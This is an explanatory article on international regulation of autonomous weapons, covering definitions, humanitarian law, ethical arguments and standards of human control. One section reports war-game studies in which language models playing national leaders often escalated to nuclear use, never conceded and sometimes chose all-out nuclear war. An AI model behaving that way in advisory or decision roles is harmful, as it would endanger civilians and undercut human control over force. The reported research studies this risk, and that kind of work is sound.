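# Regulation of autonomous weapons and human oversight of military AI

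## What autonomous weapons are and where humans enter the decision to strike

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Critics call these weapons "killer robots". The US Navy put an early example, Phalanx, into service in 1980. It is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Newer examples include many loitering munitions, which are small uncrewed aircraft that circle over an area until their sensors pick up a target, then dive onto it and explode.

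Governments have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other particular weapons. Delegates call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a definition and a set of draft rules by consensus. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the member states decided to draft an international instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. Armed forces and AI companies have also set their own limits. How far any of these rules reach depends on how an attack is divided between people and machines.

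### The steps of an attack

In simple terms, an attack has six steps. The attacker finds a possible target, identifies it, selects it over other candidates, decides to strike, engages it (applies force) and assesses the result.

Military doctrine divides the decision to strike into more steps. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes NATO's procedure for planned strikes as a series of filters. The alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Intelligence officers propose particular targets, and other staff check the evidence behind them. Reviewers then determine whether each one is a lawful military objective, and the commander approves a ranked list. Finally, just before firing, the unit in the field confirms that the object it is about to strike is the one on the list, a step called positive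 identification. The legal review can take place weeks before the strike. When a target appears unexpectedly, a smaller group of people carries out the same steps in quick succession.

On this account, target selection is a series of choices by many people, and armed forces could in principle hand any of them to a machine. The table shows who does what in four systems.

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Phalanx, in automatic mode | Harpy, a munition that hunts radars | Software that nominates targets |
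|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew and analysts watch video, sometimes with software that highlights objects | Radar searches the sky | Sensor scans for radar signals in an area people chose | Software sifts intelligence data |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Computer, using preset threat parameters | Computer, using a stored library of signals | Software proposes, analyst checks |
| Select | Crew or commander | Computer | Computer | Software ranks, a person picks |
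| Decide | Commander or crew | No separate decision; a person can halt fire | No separate decision; a match triggers the dive | Commander |
| Engage | Crew fires | Gun fires | Munition dives and explodes | People use some other weapon |
| Assess | Crew and analysts | Radar and computer | People, afterwards and by other means | People, sometimes with software |

A drone can be highly automated without being an autonomous weapon. Software may fly it and a missile may steer itself to the spot the crew has marked, but the crew still picks the target and fires. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them.

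With Phalanx, people set the parameters and switch the gun to automatic beforehand, then watch it operate. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defensive systems like this are comparatively easy to control. The user is next to the weapon, notices when the surroundings change, and has a fair idea of what will trigger it, because the only targets are projectiles in the sky.

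Harpy, a munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, operates far from its user. Before launch, people program a patrol area, load the signatures of hostile air-defence radars and set how closely a signal must match them. The munition flies to the area and circles, searching for up to two and a half hours. It compares each radar signal it detects with the stored signatures and dives onto the source of any that match. If the radar shuts down before impact, it aborts the attack. People choose the category of target, but nobody confirms the strike or needs to know beforehand where the radars are or which of them the munition will hit.

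Software that nominates targets, usually called a decision-support system, does much of the work of finding and identifying them but does not engage them. The US military's Project Maven applies computer vision to video and satellite images and labels objects for analysts. According to reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora cross-checks telephone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a certain address, and then suggests a target. At least one human decision comes between such a system's output and any use of force, although that decision can be as little as a click to confirm.

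Officials and campaigners often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as with the drone and the software that nominates targets. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, as with Phalanx in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the individual attack or stands ready to stop it, as with Harpy once its search begins. These terms are useful, but they describe only the last moments before a strike. People still shape Harpy's choice of target by compiling its library beforehand, and an analyst who approves a long list of machine-made suggestions with little scrutiny is formally in the loop but may contribute very little.

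The terms also describe how a weapon is used, which can change from one mission to the next. With Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb, for example, the pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, and the bomb's software recognises it on the approach. Rafael, the bomb's maker, says the customer's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may strike something else. The company has described automatic choice of a substitute target as a possible upgrade, which would leave the airframe and warhead unchanged.

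For this reason the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has long focused the debate on selecting and attacking targets, which it calls critical functions. Automatic navigation or fault-finding raises few legal questions. A machine can be highly autonomous in these tasks and still leave every strike to a person, while a crude device with one sensor can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike.

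### Three definitions and four weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has already selected.

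The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets, and describes how they do this. After activation, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

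The newest definition, in paragraph 25 of the GGE's September report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and must do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The engagement must be of a kind that causes loss of life.

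| System | US directive | ICRC | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | Inside | Inside | Probably inside, with room for dispute |
| Harpy | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Nominating software | Outside | Outside | Outside alone; possibly a component once linked to a weapon |

Phalanx is hard to classify, partly because of the verb "select". Britain told the GGE in 2018 that systems like Phalanx detect targets according to parameters that a controller has set, but do not both detect and select them by their own reasoning. On that reading, a gun that fires without anyone pulling a trigger is not autonomous. The requirement of lethality also makes classification difficult, since a gun that destroys an incoming missile normally kills nobody. But Phalanx can also hit crewed aircraft, and paragraph 25 is about what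 a system is capable of, so Phalanx probably qualifies. The campaign group Article 36 had objected to the word "lethal" at an earlier stage, arguing in its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it. Neither the US definition nor the ICRC's contains the word.

The verbs in the GGE's definition changed repeatedly. A November 2024 version covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By May 2025 the chair had reduced this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated that December, restored "identify" as a separate requirement, and paragraph 25 keeps it. Delegations disagreed about which weapons the definition should cover. Those that wanted all the functions joined by "and" hoped to exclude homing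 missiles and other weapons that they already use and consider lawful. Their opponents feared a loophole, since a state could give a person a token role in one function and claim that the definition no longer covered the weapon. The July 2024 draft had closed that gap by including weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The December 2025 draft had no such sentence.

Sari argues that no choice of conjunction can solve this, because people do part of the identifying and part of the selecting even for a weapon like Harpy. He proposes treating selection as including identification, and then establishing which tasks people completed before activation and which they left to the system. That test looks more useful because it replaces a dispute about a verb with facts that an armed force could document.

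A draft of June 2026 went some way in this direction. Under it, a weapon was not a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". Listing the characteristics of possible targets was not enough to exclude a weapon, so the definition would cover Harpy but not a missile fired at one known radar. But the line between a group and a category is unclear. Three rocket launchers seen in a wood are a group and "launchers in this province" is a category, but many real orders would fall between the two.

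Definitions of autonomous weapons that use the same verbs can still be read to cover different weapons, as they are with mines. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a sensor and a passing object set them off. The July 2024 draft excluded them, and Sari would too, because a mine reacts to whatever touches it without comparing it with anything. The disagreement has little practical effect because other treaties already regulate mines.

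The opening words of paragraph 25 raise a separate problem because they replace the phrase "functionally integrated" from earlier drafts with the looser "operating together." In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari explains that the earlier phrase excluded, for example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may pick up a vehicle, a second may confirm it, a program may process the data, and one of several launchers may fire. The combination can differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to establish in advance what the weapon consists of.

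The words "capable of" widen the scope again. Read literally, they cover a sensor or a program that could contribute to an autonomous attack, whether or not it ever does. Parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, must review the legality of new weapons, so on this reading they might have to review equipment that nobody would ordinarily call a weapon.

The GGE's chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids terms they understood differently. Sari doubts this, though he does not treat breadth as necessarily a flaw. One argument for breadth is that, under a narrow definition, a state could divide the finding, matching and firing among separate machines and deny that any of them was an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final session, called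 the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

The broad definition leaves it unclear when software that nominates targets counts as part of a LAWS. Maven or Habsora alone falls outside the definition because it applies no force. If an army connected such a program to armed drones and removed the analyst, the combined system would plainly be a LAWS. If the army kept the analyst but let a commander switch off the approval step, the system would arguably already be "capable" of autonomous attack.

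### Full autonomy and China's definition

Public debate often concerns "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase with no agreed meaning. Taken literally, it would describe a machine that carries out the entire targeting process, from discovering an enemy to confirming the target's legal status. Sari considers this unrealistic for any weapon now in the field, because the weapon would have to carry nearly the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters. The most commonly cited example is the Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munition, which a UN panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and said had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Even if the panel's account is accurate, it does not show that the munition did the legal and intelligence work itself.

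Many campaigners use "fully autonomous weapons" more broadly, for any weapon that selects and engages targets with no further human action. In that sense, fully autonomous weapons have been deployed at sea since 1980. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) found no single accepted definition even of LAWS. Robert Work (2021) avoided the problem in the title of *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, which applies "autonomous" to functions rather than to whole weapons. A government that says it opposes fully autonomous weapons has therefore committed itself to very little until it explains which weapons it means.

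China's position shows how much room this leaves. In 2018 its delegation told the GGE that China favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A Chinese working paper of 2022 then divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the whole task
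- no way to terminate the task once it has begun
- indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions and targets
- the ability to learn and to expand its own functions beyond what people expect

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, and none of the four systems above does. People control the attack when using the drone or the nominating software, and an operator can halt Phalanx. Harpy comes closest, but it attacks only signals that match its library, and it does not learn. Commanders would have little use for a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed regardless of target, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China's acceptable category includes any weapon that a person can suspend, provided its use complies with that law. No publicly known Chinese weapon meets the five-part description, so China can support the ban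 without giving up any weapon it is known to build.

### Legal duties and kinds of instrument

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars may be fought, already applies to all these weapons. It places three main duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low.

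A drone crew applies these duties to one vehicle at one moment, while Harpy's users have to apply them in advance to a radar they have not yet found. The ICRC concludes that when users activate a weapon like this, they must assess every strike it might carry out over the whole area and period of its operation. It considers this possible only under tight limits, including limits on the type of target. The type matters because a tank is a military objective by nature and remains one, but a civilian truck that carries soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon, so its shape does not show whether it is a military objective at the time of the strike.

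Sari disagrees about the timing. Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack, so nobody can complete it until that object has been found, which happens after launch with an autonomous weapon. Proportionality also has to be assessed then, because it depends on who and what is near the target. If Sari is right, a machine must do part of the work the law requires, whereas the ICRC insists that people must make the legal judgement themselves. For Harpy, the gap is narrow on distinction because the hostile signal defines the target category. It is wider on proportionality because a radar signal does not show who is near the antenna.

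New rules could take several forms, and the form determines what happens when a state ignores them. A treaty, such as the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, binds only the states that join it. A national policy binds a government's own officials and forces for as long as the government keeps it. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, for example, without asking Congress or another country. In a political declaration, governments state publicly how they intend to behave. A government that breaks its word may face diplomatic consequences, but breaking it is not itself illegal.

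The GGE's report is non-binding, according to Reuters coverage of the talks (Le Poidevin, 2026), though states may draw on it to write an instrument. Parts of its content bind states anyway because they restate existing law. In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, these included the ban on attacking civilians with these weapons. The draft listed more specific measures, such as limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against which types of target, only as things states "should" do.

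## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision

No treaty in force expressly requires a person to decide on each strike. Supporters of such a rule mainly make five arguments, about legal judgement, responsibility, dignity, unpredictable failures and escalation. Opponents reply that frightened or angry soldiers are poor judges and that machines might spare more civilians. Some of the five arguments support requiring a person to approve every attack, but for others it may be enough that people set tight limits before activating the weapon.

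### Legal judgement

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgement. Under the proportionality rule, commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the value of a target changes as a battle develops, so applying the rule takes moral evaluation as well as estimation. Asaro also assumes that programs can only carry out calculations that people have specified, and he concludes that a person must make the evaluation before each attack. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, noted in a 2013 report that lawyers explain the rule with phrases like "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". He left open whether anyone could translate these into a computer program.

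Distinction can require similar judgement when a civilian may be taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it threatens enough harm, causes that harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe, and no sensor measures his purpose. Asaro contrasts such cases with chess, where a computer could beat the world champion because fixed rules define the whole game.

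The most ambitious reply is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would check each action a weapon was about to take against rules derived from humanitarian law and the commander's orders, and block any action the rules prohibited. The software would not need to understand the law, and its designers could make it hold fire in uncertain cases. But someone would still have to specify how many civilian deaths destroying a particular bridge could justify on a particular day.

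A more modest reply is that people can make the evaluation in advance. The commander judges proportionality for a limited area and period, and the machine then operates within those limits. Heyns thought that legality would depend on the setting. A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. This seems right, because advance judgement is plausible over open sea, where a commander can know that few civilians are present, but much less so in a town, where civilians may arrive after the launch.

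### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI might have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the killing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

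He starts from the just war principle that someone must be justly answerable for the deaths an army causes. He argues that an army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. There must also be identifiable people for the rules of war to bind.

Sparrow then argues that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or if it has learned from experience and now behaves in ways they could not predict or control. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. The more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. An artillery officer answers for shells that land off target, but shells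 do not choose their targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, which Sparrow does not expect of any foreseeable weapon. He likens such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

The argument applies only to machines with that much independence. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and by his reasoning it is still fair to blame the officer who launches a Harpy. He also accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a time. He doubts that armies would keep the approval step, because combat is getting faster, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and a state that removed operators would gain an advantage that others would want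 to match. Even with human approval, it is unclear how far a pilot is to blame for firing because an AI display wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think he overlooked the possibility that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This answers much of the worry about fairness, since a general who agrees knows the risk. It does less for the victims' relatives, because the general could accept the punishment without being able to explain why the machine selected those people. Heyns suggested measures that would help with this, including a recorder on each weapon and a compulsory review of every lethal attack. (Criminal liability is a separate matter, which depends on what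 a commander knew or should have known.) The article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the responsibility gap altogether and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

### Dignity

Heyns and Asaro would object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it obeyed the law and a general had agreed to answer for it. Heyns argues that whoever takes a life, even that of an enemy fighter in war, must deliberate about it and bear the moral cost of the death. Machines can do neither, because they "lack morality and mortality". If it is wrong in principle for them to decide whom to kill, he argues, no other consideration can justify using them, however well they perform. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom similarly objected in *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) that a machine would have the power to end a life whose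 value it could not understand.

Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from due process. People on trial have a right to a hearing before other people, who can ask whether a rule fits the case. He thinks no level of accuracy would justify replacing the judges with a program, and that a decision to kill calls for the same human consideration. A commander may delegate the decision to a subordinate, who is also a responsible person, but not to a device. Asaro adds that a human must actually make the decision, because an operator who approves a stream of targets without enough time or information may be "no better than an automaton".

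Critics reply that accepted weapons already kill without understanding what a life is. This point was central to the debate in 2016. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than many opponents admit, but still argued that such targeting fails to respect the enemy. A response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the difference from conventional weapons illusory. Artillery crews, for example, fire at map coordinates and may never learn whom they killed.

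A person who chooses coordinates for a strike does so because of what is there, while a munition that searches for anything matching a profile may kill someone whom nobody has considered. But soldiers who shell an enemy trench also give little thought to individuals, so anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity has to explain why the shelling is acceptable. Civilians also have dignity, and if a machine would kill five bystanders where soldiers would have killed ten, the five who would be spared have a strong interest in its use. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, records other criticisms of relying on dignity in this debate.

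The argument also covers only some weapons. It gives no reason to stop Phalanx from shooting down a missile, but it does support a ban on weapons that target people. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for any treaty to include such a ban.

### Unpredictable failures

Harpy compares signals with a library that people compiled. A system that has learned from examples is harder to predict, because nobody wrote down the features it relies on. It may recognise tanks well in the conditions its training images covered, but badly in snow, smoke or a new kind of camouflage. Unfamiliar conditions keep arising in war, partly because the enemy tries to create them. In a 2011 article that Asaro quotes, Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, warned that even fairly sophisticated software can fail outside the situations its designers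 planned for, because it lacks common sense.

Errors become more dangerous when autonomous weapons are used in large numbers. A thousand munitions with the same software and sensors would probably misread the same object in the same way, and might do so before anyone noticed a pattern. Soldiers in a company differ in eyesight, temperament and experience, so the others often don't repeat one soldier's mistake. An enemy who found a way to deceive one of the munitions could deceive them all. Heyns warned that autonomous systems can be "brittle" and that even unlikely errors can be catastrophic. He expected their behaviour to be especially hard to predict when they encountered other autonomous systems.

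These premises support requiring a human decision only if the person would catch the error, which is the weakest point in the argument. Heyns himself pointed out that a machine may act within nanoseconds on information its supervisor cannot examine, so the power to override it is mostly theoretical. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch such errors. If they rarely do, approving each strike adds little safety, and an army would do better to test the weapon in harsher conditions, launch fewer at once and restrict where and how long they operate. Identical software also has one advantage, since engineers who find a fault can correct it in every unit.

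### Escalation and the crisis simulations

The last of the five arguments is that if both sides deploy weapons that respond to each other automatically, one weapon's mistake or warning shot may set off a series of responses before any leader knows that fighting has begun. Asaro compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index.

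Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that leaders have other ways to prevent this. They can withhold permission to open fire, keep weapons away from a tense border, or program them to pause after a first exchange. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the 2010 crash. But nobody can halt both sides of a war the way an exchange halts trading, so each side would have to trust the other to pause. Defenders can add that losing a drone kills nobody and gives leaders less reason to retaliate. Heyns warned, however, that a government that risks few of its own people may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

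Recent simulations with language models offer some evidence on whether machines tend to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

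In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The share for individual models ranged from 64% to 86%. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level.

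GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. The 95% figure appears to count every move at or above a certain point on the scale, and some of the higher moves, such as a threat of strategic attack, are threats and not strikes.

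*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers tested eight models on thousands of variations of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

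Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so different models cannot fully explain the contrast. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could win or lose, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with a fixed list of answers and no opponent. The comparison suggests that a model's behaviour in one setting poorly predicts its behaviour in another. Neither study included human players, but Payne cites an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

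Both studies are indirect evidence about weapons and bear more closely on software that advises commanders. The models chose national strategy from written descriptions, whereas a loitering munition matches sensor readings to a target profile. No human leader had to keep up with the models, so the studies also left out speed, which is central to Asaro's worry. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He also suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the models may have lacked anything like it.

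### Machines without fear or anger

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin regards a robot's lack of fear as an advantage. He considers it safe to assume that people will go on waging war, and he wants to reduce the harm. Soldiers kill unlawfully out of panic, rage or revenge, and *Robots in War*, by Lin, Bekey and Abney, adds fatigue and low morale as causes. A robot would feel none of these and have no instinct to save itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching stranger is armed may shoot to stay alive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. A robot could also combine information from more sensors than a person can follow and record what everyone on the battlefield did, including the soldiers on its own side.

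Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he does not claim that such robots exist yet. He would accept them only once they caused fewer civilian casualties than soldiers do. The comparison with real soldiers is the strength of his case, because critics cannot refute it by listing a robot's possible errors unless they also compare them with the errors people make. Heyns reports the view that if robots met this standard, armies might even have a duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have said that armies with precise bombs should use them instead of less discriminating ones.

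Asaro gives two answers. First, remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear, without automating the decision to fire. Second, if a program could distinguish civilians better than people can, a human operator could use its advice and still make the final decision. The second answer is strong as long as the operator has time and a working radio link. If either is missing, the only options are an autonomous attack or no attack. The advice also doesn't help if the operator ignores it, and the angry soldier in Arkin's account is the most likely to do that.

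Emotion has benefits that Arkin's comparison can leave out. Soldiers sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, and Heyns feared that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order. If a government ordered an attack on its own citizens, machines would be more likely to obey, and their lack of anger would not protect those citizens.

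Russia made a similar claim about reduced harm at a preparatory meeting of the CCW's member states in September 2026. Its delegate saw no convincing arguments for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The delegate said that autonomous weapons already had big advantages that could "significantly reduce the negative impact of their use" in humanitarian terms, but gave no casualty figures or examples. The delegate also did not propose a performance test, which Arkin makes a condition of acceptance.

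Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Austria replied, in effect, that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. The two governments therefore disagree mainly about who should define adequate control.

### The Martens clause

These moral arguments are not law, but the Martens clause may give some of them legal weight. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, and Additional Protocol I contains a modern version. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect civilians and combatants even in cases no treaty covers. Heyns describes it as a binding rule that prohibits weapons contrary to public conscience. On his reading, if people widely find it abhorrent to let machines decide whom to kill,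 weapons that make that decision are already unlawful.

One obstacle is that opinion is hard to measure. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, which is evidence of widespread concern. But a country can support regulation without believing that the weapons are already illegal, and several military powers do not even want new rules. The idea of humanity is no easier to apply, since Arkin can also appeal to it by arguing that a weapon that killed fewer civilians would have some claim to be the humane choice.

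Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the interpretation of other rules. The record favours the narrower view. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice invoked the clause but found no comprehensive ban on those weapons in treaty or customary law. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2014) likewise argued for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, partly to clarify existing law and partly to cover the weapons' development and production. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate a ban, but it probably cannot replace one.

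### If machines became more accurate than people

If machines met Arkin's test by causing fewer civilian casualties than trained soldiers in the same conditions, the argument from unpredictable failures would be much weaker, provided that the tests covered unfamiliar conditions and rare disasters, not just average performance. A fleet of munitions could have a better average record than soldiers and still contain a fault that affected every unit at once.

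Greater machine accuracy would only partly undermine the argument from legal judgement. Investigators can check a machine's record of identifying civilians, since there is usually a correct answer. But there is often no correct answer to whether ten civilian deaths were excessive for the capture of a bridge, so it is unclear what greater accuracy would mean in such cases. People would still have to make that judgement, though they could sometimes make it in advance.

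Accurate machines would still kill some people unlawfully, so the issue of responsibility would remain, though for fewer deaths. Greater accuracy would not reduce the risk of escalation, because a strike on the intended target can provoke retaliation as easily as a mistake can. It might increase that risk if governments used accurate weapons more freely.

As the technology improves, a case for human control that rests only on compliance with the law becomes weaker. The dignity argument would not be affected, since Heyns and Asaro framed it for machines that perform well. This helps to explain why Stop Killer Robots complained in August 2026 that the Geneva talks had come to focus on legal compliance and risked playing down the wider importance of human control.

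The surviving arguments support different rules. The dignity argument most clearly supports requiring a person to decide on each attack, but only when the targets are people. Having an officer agree beforehand to answer for the weapon would largely meet Sparrow's concern about responsibility. To prevent escalation, political leaders would need to keep control over when and where their forces may open fire, without having to approve every shot.

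## What counts as human control over a weapon

Campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the UN draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An attack can meet one of these similarly worded standards and fail another. In September 2026 governments argued for days over the order of the words in the UN version.

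### Three standards

Article 36 proposed meaningful human control in 2013. The group reasoned from two cases it expected most people to reject: a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" excludes the second case. By 2016 the group had specified that a person in control needs a weapon that behaves predictably, accurate information about the weapon and the target's surroundings, enough time to judge and intervene, and a system that holds someone to account. Neither of the other standards requires this much understanding of each attack.

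Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) divide the standard into two problems for armies: how to make the human contribution good enough, through training and design, and which decisions to reserve for people. They consider the second more important because it governs the last interaction between a person and the weapon before the weapon applies force. Even a well-trained operator with excellent displays contributes little if the machine makes every important decision.

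The US standard, in Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Officials check the design before a weapon enters service. US officials have explained that the appropriate level differs between weapons and situations, and that exercising judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides why, when and where to launch a Harpy can therefore meet the standard, although nobody approves its dive onto the target. The standard sets no minimum for what an operator must know about a particular strike.

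The UN wording requires control as well as judgement, so a commander must think carefully before launching a weapon, and someone must be able to limit its effects. The wording lets the kind of control vary with the weapon and the setting, so it drops Article 36's fixed demands on every attack. Belgium told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control" (automatic transcript of the session, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

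An analyst who approves a machine-suggested target every twenty seconds and cannot check any of them fails Article 36's test. Whether this arrangement meets the US standard depends on whether the commander's earlier judgement about the whole operation is enough. Under the UN wording, it also depends on what limits the commander placed on the operation. A ship's crew that switches Phalanx to automatic during a missile attack and stays beside it would probably meet all three standards.

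None of the standards sets a threshold that an inspector could measure. Ukraine's delegate acknowledged in the September debate that the group had not entirely defined "control" or "judgment", and said that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy. Ukraine wanted states to adopt that strategy "with our eyes open", and supported adding criteria such as a human determination that the attack's anticipated effects would be lawful.

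### Two philosophical conditions

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what makes control meaningful. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility under which people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The presence of refugees in a lorry is a reason not to attack it, so a system that tracks reasons would hold its fire. The "system" includes the machine and the people and procedures around it. Harpy's sensor responds to one relevant fact, the presence of a hostile radar signal, but not to whether there is a school beside the antenna. The army's planners could make up for this by checking beforehand that the search area contains no schools. Together,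 the planners and the munition would then respond to a reason that the munition alone does not respond to.

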